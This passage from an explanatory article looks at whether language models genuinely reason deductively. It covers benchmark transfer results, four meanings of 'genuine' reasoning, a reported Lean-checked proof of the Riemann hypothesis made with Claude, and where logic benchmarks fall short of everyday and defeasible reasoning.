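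The result doesn't show that every high scorer has a general skill, since BERT's training didn't carry over even to problems of the same type from a different generator. The Llama and BERT experiments differ in model size, prior knowledge and variety of problems, among other things. Llama also learned to write out proofs, while BERT learned only labels, and there is some evidence that this difference matters. Vompa and Tammet trained small models both to answer immediately and to write out steps. On labels-first problems, these models' immediate answers were about 19 points more accurate than those of models trained on answers alone.

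Transfer can also fail between skills that seem closely related. In LogicSkills, training a small Llama model to translate English into logic barely improved its ability to pick valid conclusions.

### Four meanings of "genuine" reasoning

People who disagree about whether models "genuinely reason" often mean different things by the phrase. It has at least four meanings, each requiring different evidence.

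| Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model produces valid arguments. | proofs that a program checks step by step |
| Its answers depend on the logic and not on wording or content. | the same logic with new words, topics, distractors or generators |
| An internal process follows logical rules. | measurements of internal states, and experiments that change them |
| The model understands the premises. | none of the benchmarks isolates this |

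Answer accuracy alone supports only the weaker claim that the model usually gives the right label on items of this kind.

Proof checking settles the first question for each proof, but it can't show how the model will do on different items. That requires robustness tests, which can show that a model isn't reasoning deductively, as they did with BERT, but can't prove that it is, because there are always variations that nobody has tried. The standard also shouldn't be perfection. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than half of a group of academic mathematicians solved an abstract reasoning puzzle. Most people do much better when the same puzzle is about a familiar rule, such as the legal drinking age.

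Research on how models reach their answers internally is at an early stage. Vompa and Tammet found signals inside their small models that showed which intermediate conclusions were provable, and these signals became clearer as they added layers. For rules with one condition, the answer to a problem with a d-step proof could emerge after as few as log₂ d layers. That fits a model that merges "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", which halves the length of the chain each time. For rules with three conditions, the answer took about d layers to emerge, which fits applying the rules one round at a time. Both methods are sound, so a model may follow logical rules without following the ones in a textbook proof. But Vompa and Tammet describe these explanations as interpretations, and no comparable study has traced how a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro solves a QMFOL item.

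*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites 2025 research that identified internal mechanisms in large models for reasoning independently of content, but found them mixed with world knowledge. This is consistent with the overlapping directions that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured. A model can thus give nearly unbiased answers (the second meaning) while its internal process is less separate from world knowledge than a theorem prover's (the third).

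Understanding is the hardest standard to test with these benchmarks, because the validity of a deduction depends on its form. Prover9 can prove that Tom is an Ocellated turkey without knowing what a turkey is. It meets the first and third standards completely, yet few people would say that it understands the story. Benchmarks such as FLD and JustLogic deliberately remove the link between their sentences and the world, which removes most of what a test of understanding would need.

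Benchmarks such as JustLogic still test whether a model interprets logical words correctly. One JustLogic premise is that some people "mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly". GPT-4o treated this as leaving the growth of roses open, although "mistakenly" implies that the belief is false. A theorem prover can't make this mistake, because a person or another program has to translate the sentence into logic first.

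### Computer-checked proofs in mathematics

In late 2026, AI systems produced deductions far beyond anything in these benchmarks. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (*Understanding AI*, November 2026). "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that the community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

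This shows that the system can produce valid deductions, including very long ones, which answers the first of the four questions for that system. It also rules out two of the rival explanations. Claude can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found, and Lean would have rejected any invalid step suggested by surface patterns. Mathematical knowledge helped, but this is not an objection because any known theorem used in a Lean proof must itself have a checked proof.

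Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so the proof is not the work of the model alone. A single success also gives no error rate, because a researcher can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes, while a benchmark counts every failure. And Lean checks only the finished proof, not how the model found it.

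The proof is also little evidence of how well a model reads English premises. In Lean, the statement to prove is already a formula. People have to confirm that it expresses the intended conjecture, but only once, for a statement that mathematicians have studied for over a century. Each FOLIO item requires a fresh reading of about six ordinary sentences, and a wrong reading can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean would accept the faulty formula for "some of those who apply for a Schengen Visa get it" as readily as the correct one. A proof also doesn't test whether a model can recognize that premises leave a question open, which is the correct answer for about a third of the items in most three-label benchmarks.

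### What the items leave out

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would show only part of everyday reasoning. Every premise in the test items is taken to be certain, precise and explicitly stated, and no conclusion ever has to be withdrawn.

*Vague words* cause trouble because a predicate in first-order logic either applies to a thing or doesn't. Suppose that a man two meters tall is tall, and that if a man is tall, so is a man one millimeter shorter. Both premises sound reasonable, but applying the second a thousand times proves that a man one meter tall is tall. A benchmark would label that conclusion "true". Sensible people reject it and decide that something is wrong with the premises, but none of the three labels allows for that answer.

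In conversation, people normally leave obvious premises unstated because listeners supply them. FOLIO's reviewers had to add such premises by hand. A model that fills in missing premises will be more useful in practice, but it may lose points on a benchmark that forbids outside knowledge.

Uncertain premises weaken a conclusion even when the argument is valid. If an argument has n premises and each is 95% likely, the probability of the conclusion is at least 1 − 0.05n. That minimum is 90% for two premises and 50% for ten. A longer proof can therefore provide less support than a shorter one with premises that are each less likely. The three labels don't capture this difference.

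The meaning of everyday language also departs from textbook logic in systematic ways. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on 200 short arguments of ten types. In four of these types, logic and ordinary judgment come apart as follows:

| Argument | Standard logic | Everyday judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Two plus two is not five. Therefore, if two plus two is five, a blue car is outside. | valid | rejected |
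| You must tell the truth. Therefore, you must tell the truth or lie. | valid | rejected |
| You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake. | invalid | accepted |
| It might be raining. Therefore, it might not be raining. | invalid | accepted |

The reasoning models were almost perfect on arguments where logic and everyday judgment agree. Where the two differ, as in the argument about the blue car, their answers followed logic nearly every time. Some models without reasoning training came closer to everyday judgment. Asking for common sense in the prompt moved answers toward everyday judgment, but those of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still matched logic about as often. The researchers chose the everyday labels themselves instead of surveying people, so the labels may exaggerate how much people agree.

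These results also count against the idea that reasoning models only judge what sounds plausible, because nothing about the blue car sounds plausible. A model may have memorized the textbook definition of "if", and one sample answer cites it, but it still has to apply that definition to a sentence it has probably never seen. Following the textbook definition earns points on FOLIO or QMFOL, but it can also make a model a poor judge of what people mean.

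In *defeasible* reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we take this back when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In deductive reasoning, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. *DERELAB* (2026) tests defeasible revisions and finds that most models tend to keep their earlier conclusion when new evidence conflicts with it. This bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 had a bias score of 0.94 on rules with exceptions, compared with 0.25 on simpler problems about what members of a category inherit. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, so this weakness, like the content effect, may depend on whether the model works through the problem before it answers.
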